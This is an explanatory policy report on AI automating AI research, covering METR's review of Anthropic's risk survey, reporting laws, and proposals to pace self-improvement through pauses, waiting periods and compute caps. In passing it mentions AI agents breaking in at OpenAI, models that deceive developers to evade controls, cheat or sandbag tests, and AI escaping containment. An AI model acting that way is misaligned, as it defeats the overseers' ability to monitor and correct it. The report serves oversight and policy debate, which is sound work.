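Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work could no longer provide the evidence needed for step 2 because Claude already scored near the top, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how much can go wrong with such a survey.

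The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

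Five of the 16 participants chose a higher answer, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify what they meant. The company concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.

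There may have been good reasons for each of these changes. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and nothing in them suggested strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any answers that mistakenly implied less risk stayed in the data. The survey's wording could also have pushed answers toward less risk. The survey told employees that their answers would help decide whether Anthropic could rule out a higher risk level, and it described the key question as being about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

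METR also objected that Anthropic's argument would have ruled out full automation but not a dangerous form of partial automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested this, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. The outside evidence existed only because the model was public. If a company kept a similar model for its own use, reviewers would have only the company's tests and the opinions of its staff.

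The review was also slow. METR began on 6 March and published the result on 8 May. By then Anthropic had the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic could have blocked publication entirely, though it didn't remove anything. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details.

Some of the problems are easy to fix. METR recommends surveying more people, using neutral wording, and either adding an answer such as "below 1%" or letting employees write any percentage. It also suggests tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which could give earlier warning than a survey. The shortage of good tests is harder to fix. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that in its next report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests had reached their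 limit.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. And they must report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe.

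The law defines catastrophic risk by events such as mass deaths or more than a billion dollars of damage. A company whose research had doubled in speed would not have to report that. It might mention the speedup in its risk assessment, but the law doesn't require it to report how much of the research AI does or which decisions people still make.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Incident reports can reveal what has gone wrong, but research could become almost fully automated without any incident.

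The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send regulators a report on each of their most capable models. This requirement applies to models placed on the European market, so a company might not have to report a model that it used only to build its successor. It would have to report the successor when releasing it in Europe, but by then the research that produced the successor would be over.

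Chan, Winter and colleagues similarly conclude that existing mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify which indicators companies should report.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

Voluntary reporting has produced a lot of information, but companies can choose the figures that suit them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect companies to share strong benchmark results for marketing and recruitment, and think they might leave out weak ones. They rate information about AI's part in major decisions as highly sensitive because it reveals strategy. That information is also one of the best ways to tell partial automation from full self-building, so under a voluntary system companies may withhold what overseers most need to know.

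Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider standard reports to governments and independent auditors. The reports would cover three subjects:

- whether an intelligence explosion is likely, including how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems
- whether one has begun, including the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of algorithmic progress
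- whether people still have control, including how companies decide to give AI a larger role and what incidents have occurred

A serious objection to disclosure is that details of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same. Anthropic gave this reason for removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Confidential reports to governments would reduce the problem. Governments could also publish only totals for the whole industry, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest for some indicators. But when only a few companies matter, totals can hide one company pulling ahead, and each company can subtract its own figure to learn something about its rivals.

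Confidential reports would also attract spies and hackers. A list of the actions AI can take without review might show an attacker where a company's defences are weakest. Governments could lower this risk by collecting less information. They probably don't need the details of a training method to learn whether a company lets its AI systems launch training runs.

Some indicators are much harder to collect than others. Companies could fairly easily report the number of researchers and compute's share of spending from their existing staff records and accounts. Recording how researchers spend their time would require new software and could invade their privacy. Checking past work for defects would take skilled people away from their other tasks, and controlled trials would also mean recruiting expensive experts. It makes sense to require the easily reported figures first, along with permission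 lists and reports of serious incidents, and to use the more demanding studies where that information raises concerns.

Compulsory reports could still mislead. If crossing a threshold brought new obligations, companies would have a reason to choose the method that put them just below it. Even honest figures can be hard to interpret. METR says much of the redacted evidence from its investigation of Anthropic had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organisations very uncertain. Governments would therefore also need their own experts, or independent auditors with access like METR's. Mowshowitz also suggests Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full findings. That would be quicker than passing a reporting law, but it would cover only one company at one moment.

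If AI development sped up greatly, a report every three months would often be out of date when it arrived. Regular reports would work better if companies also had to notify the government before certain changes, such as letting AI approve its own experiments or start a large training run. The government could then ask questions while the people who understood the old process were still running it.

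## Can the pace of self-improvement be limited?

A company can choose to limit the pace, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work. The steps they took on their own were small, and most of their research continued. Limiting the pace enough to delay full self-building by years would probably require several companies, and eventually several countries, to accept the same rules and check on one another.

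### A joint pause

The most demanding proposal is a joint pause by all the leading developers. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or temporarily stop if the others did so too and everyone could verify it. An agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges both.

A pause needs a trigger, an end and a judge, and each is hard to settle. The trigger might be a model that can run a whole training project without people, or research that has doubled in speed. A fixed end date is easy to check but could arrive before anyone has solved the problem that caused the pause. The pause could instead last until a safety condition is met, such as a monitoring method that outside testers have failed to defeat, but that could take years. A judge is necessary because the evidence will often be ambiguous, as it is in the dispute over whether Anthropic has crossed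 its own threshold for speed.

The parties would also have to verify that everyone had stopped. Arms control offers a partial model. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites and watched missiles being destroyed. But a missile silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose, while a training run happens inside a data centre, on chips that could also be used to serve customers. Detecting a secret run is a lower standard than verifying that there is none, but Anthropic says even that is much harder than with other technologies. Developers would also be strongly tempted to cheat, because one that kept going while the others paused could take the lead. Earlier verification systems took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think the world has that long to build one for AI.

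Pausing large training runs might not be enough to limit the pace of self-improvement. If better algorithms are now the main source of progress, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says, developers could spend the pause improving their methods in small experiments. They could then train a much better model as soon as the pause ended.

Inspectors inside the companies could see some of this work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September, and the company has since begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators can check companies that let them in, but this access doesn't help them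 find undeclared projects.

### Slowing down without stopping

Governments could also limit the pace without halting development. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider letting a company keep using AI for research only while it meets certain conditions, such as reliable monitoring of its automated research. They also suggest considering having outsiders evaluate a model before the company uses it internally. Governments could require companies to run some tests on networks with no outside connection, so that an AI could not escape or leak a model.

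A limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period would control the pace more directly. Suppose a law allowed a gain of 10 points a year on Epoch AI's index, where the best score has recently risen by about 15. A company that reached the limit in August would have to wait until the new year to make further gains. But capabilities are hard to measure, and a model's score can depend heavily on how testers treat cheating, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies would also have a reason to build models that did worse on the official test than in real work.

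Self-improvement could also be limited at data centres. Chan and colleagues propose that governments, data-centre operators and AI companies prepare ways to pause particular research workloads. In an emergency, an operator could then quickly stop the agents working on a successor while the data centre kept serving customers with little disruption. But someone has to know which jobs are research, and an operator may see only that the chips are busy.

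In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) favours a "speed limit" on self-improvement as one of five principles for legislation. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it.

A required wait before a model could help build its successor would set a minimum length for each round of self-improvement. With a 75-day wait, fewer than five rounds would fit into a year, even if training took no time. Outsiders could also use the wait to study the model. A 90-day wait would be long enough for an investigation the length of METR's at Anthropic. But a company might get around the rule by making many small improvements, none of them "significant" by itself.

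Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research. A cap would let regulators count chips instead of judging how dangerous each model is, but they would still have to distinguish research from other uses of the same chips.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the break-in by its own agents in July 2026. In August it said it was also pausing parts of its work on Astra, its next model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons the July incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI planned to secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more alignment research. Heath's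 *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was moving resources towards safety.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay of GPT-6 Astra perhaps the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. The delay was short, though, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September, about two weeks after publishing its plans.

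Later restrictions had a larger effect on the Astra models' compute but not on total compute. Compute for the Astra models fell by 59.2%, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of that fall. The change may still have reduced the risk if the other models were less dangerous. But the restrictions were a weak limit on the pace of research, because the work could move to a model they didn't cover.

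Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all leading companies instead of one-off decisions. He also said companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents, and should use the extra time to build those controls.

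### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

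As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model (one that advances the state of the art) before using it for research on capabilities. Amodei recommends that a law require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay that matters in a commercial race may barely affect when AI becomes dangerous. In the AI Futures Project's model, the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

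The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run but not its research. During the delay, researchers and their agents can keep looking for better methods. The run can use whatever they have found by the time it starts in January, so the new model may be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. The company loses the help that the new model would have given during those six weeks.

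Suppose a company works without its new model for 42 days. If the model would make research 6% faster, the company would lose about two and a half days of research. If the model would make research 50% faster, it would lose about three weeks. Such a delay therefore matters more as models become more useful for research.

The 14-day wait could slow progress more because it would apply again to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it in place the whole time AI is taking over research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the first delay would be about two months and the second about three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide ranges, and the figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that the rule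 covers every small improvement from January 2027.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for people to lose control (Häggström, 2026). Even if all progress stopped during each wait, six waits would add only 84 days.

Anthropic's measures clearly gain only a modest amount of time. They may improve safety more than the delay suggests, since the company could enter January with the same forecast for dangerous AI but 18,000 fewer security issues. Lifland also sees value in practising a waiting period before anyone needs a longer one.

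### Would a slowdown help the least careful?

A common objection to slowing down is that the careful companies would stop and the careless ones would catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. By continuing, each can take the lead if its rival slows down and avoid falling behind if its rival continues. Each therefore has a reason to continue whatever its rival does, and they end up in the race that neither wanted.

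Anthropic accepts much of this argument. It says that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company led. A slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

Binding rules could change the incentives, and many people building AI have asked for them. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Pachocki also signed it. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026). Amodei says some useful agreements between companies are legally difficult and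 would need government support.

Competition with China makes the pace harder to limit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the race can't slow down, and describes Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies stopped completely and Chinese developers kept their present pace, that lead would be gone within a year.

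How serious this is depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. He opposes a full stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

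By Amodei's figures, the United States could not halt completely for the year or two he thinks would help without losing its lead. It could gain more time by slowing down instead of stopping, or by also slowing China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports limits on chip exports and cooperation on safety. The White House has taken modest first steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline can't show either government that the other has stopped training.

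### Favouritism and lost benefits

Limits on AI development would give governments power over a very valuable industry. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow research at every company except a favourite. A rule can also favour one company unintentionally. Suppose the leading company scores 166 on Epoch AI's index and its rival scores 160. If each may gain at most 10 points a year, the rival can catch up only if the leader gains fewer. If the rule instead caps every company's score at 170 for the year, the rival can close the gap, but the leader has less reason to invest. Critics of the July statement also suspected the companies of *regulatory capture*, or shaping regulation to serve their own interests.

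Clear rules and a judge independent of companies and politicians would reduce this danger. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but expects its judgments to be disputed, because the science of assessing AI risk is still weak.

Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, many people could die because of a delay of even a few months. The harm depends on the kind of limit. A ban on training would delay every later use of AI, while a waiting period would keep a new model out of research on its own successors for a time but could still let hospitals and biologists use it.

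Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because the models of the time were so weak that researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn much more from a pause now.

### Companies that warn and keep racing

Some critics doubt that the companies mean what they say, and think their warnings about self-improvement can look like a business strategy. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic called for the option of a pause days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

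In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and objecting that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed, including safety researchers and supporters of faster AI development.

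Amodei's defence is that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which job candidates choose the company for its safety practices and rivals copy those practices to compete for staff. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, which he considers a bad trade if even the best current practices are inadequate.

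Häggström goes further and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its rivals do. The case for this is stronger if the company's example could influence governments or other companies. If it couldn't, stopping might mainly remove one of the more cautious developers from the frontier of AI development. No leading company has stopped, so we don't know which would happen.

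The criticism weakens the case for relying on voluntary promises. A company that dropped one commitment to pause could drop another, and Anthropic describes its own 14-day wait as an experiment. The criticism doesn't refute the case for limits, because a company can be right about a danger and still add to it.

### Keeping people in the work

Some people want to rule out full self-building. Amodei thinks it would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company" to let AI build one successor after another without human intervention or understanding. OpenAI is less definite. It says that the benefits of automated research don't make rapid RSI a goal worth pursuing in itself, and that any decision to pursue it must depend on human control and informed democratic choice.

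With only a waiting period, a company could still let the model design, train and test its successor alone once the 90 days had passed. A ban on full self-building would have to name the decisions that people must still make, such as choosing research goals, approving the tests and starting the main training run. It would also need a way to check that people understood what they were approving, because approval could otherwise become a formality.

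In a 2025 paper, Meta researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue for a different aim, "co-improvement", in which developers deliberately make AI better at doing research with people, from the first idea to the final experiment. People would improve along with the AI instead of handing over the work. Weston and Foerster expect this to be safer than autonomous self-improvement, because people would stay involved throughout, and faster, because full autonomy may take a long time.

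For now, some evidence supports co-improvement, in which people stay involved in AI research. Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents, for example, did better with directions from people, so a company that wanted the fastest progress would have a good reason to keep its researchers involved. If people stopped improving the AI's work, keeping them involved would slow the company down. Co-improvement would then need a rule to protect it, because a company that removed its researchers could move ahead of those that kept them.
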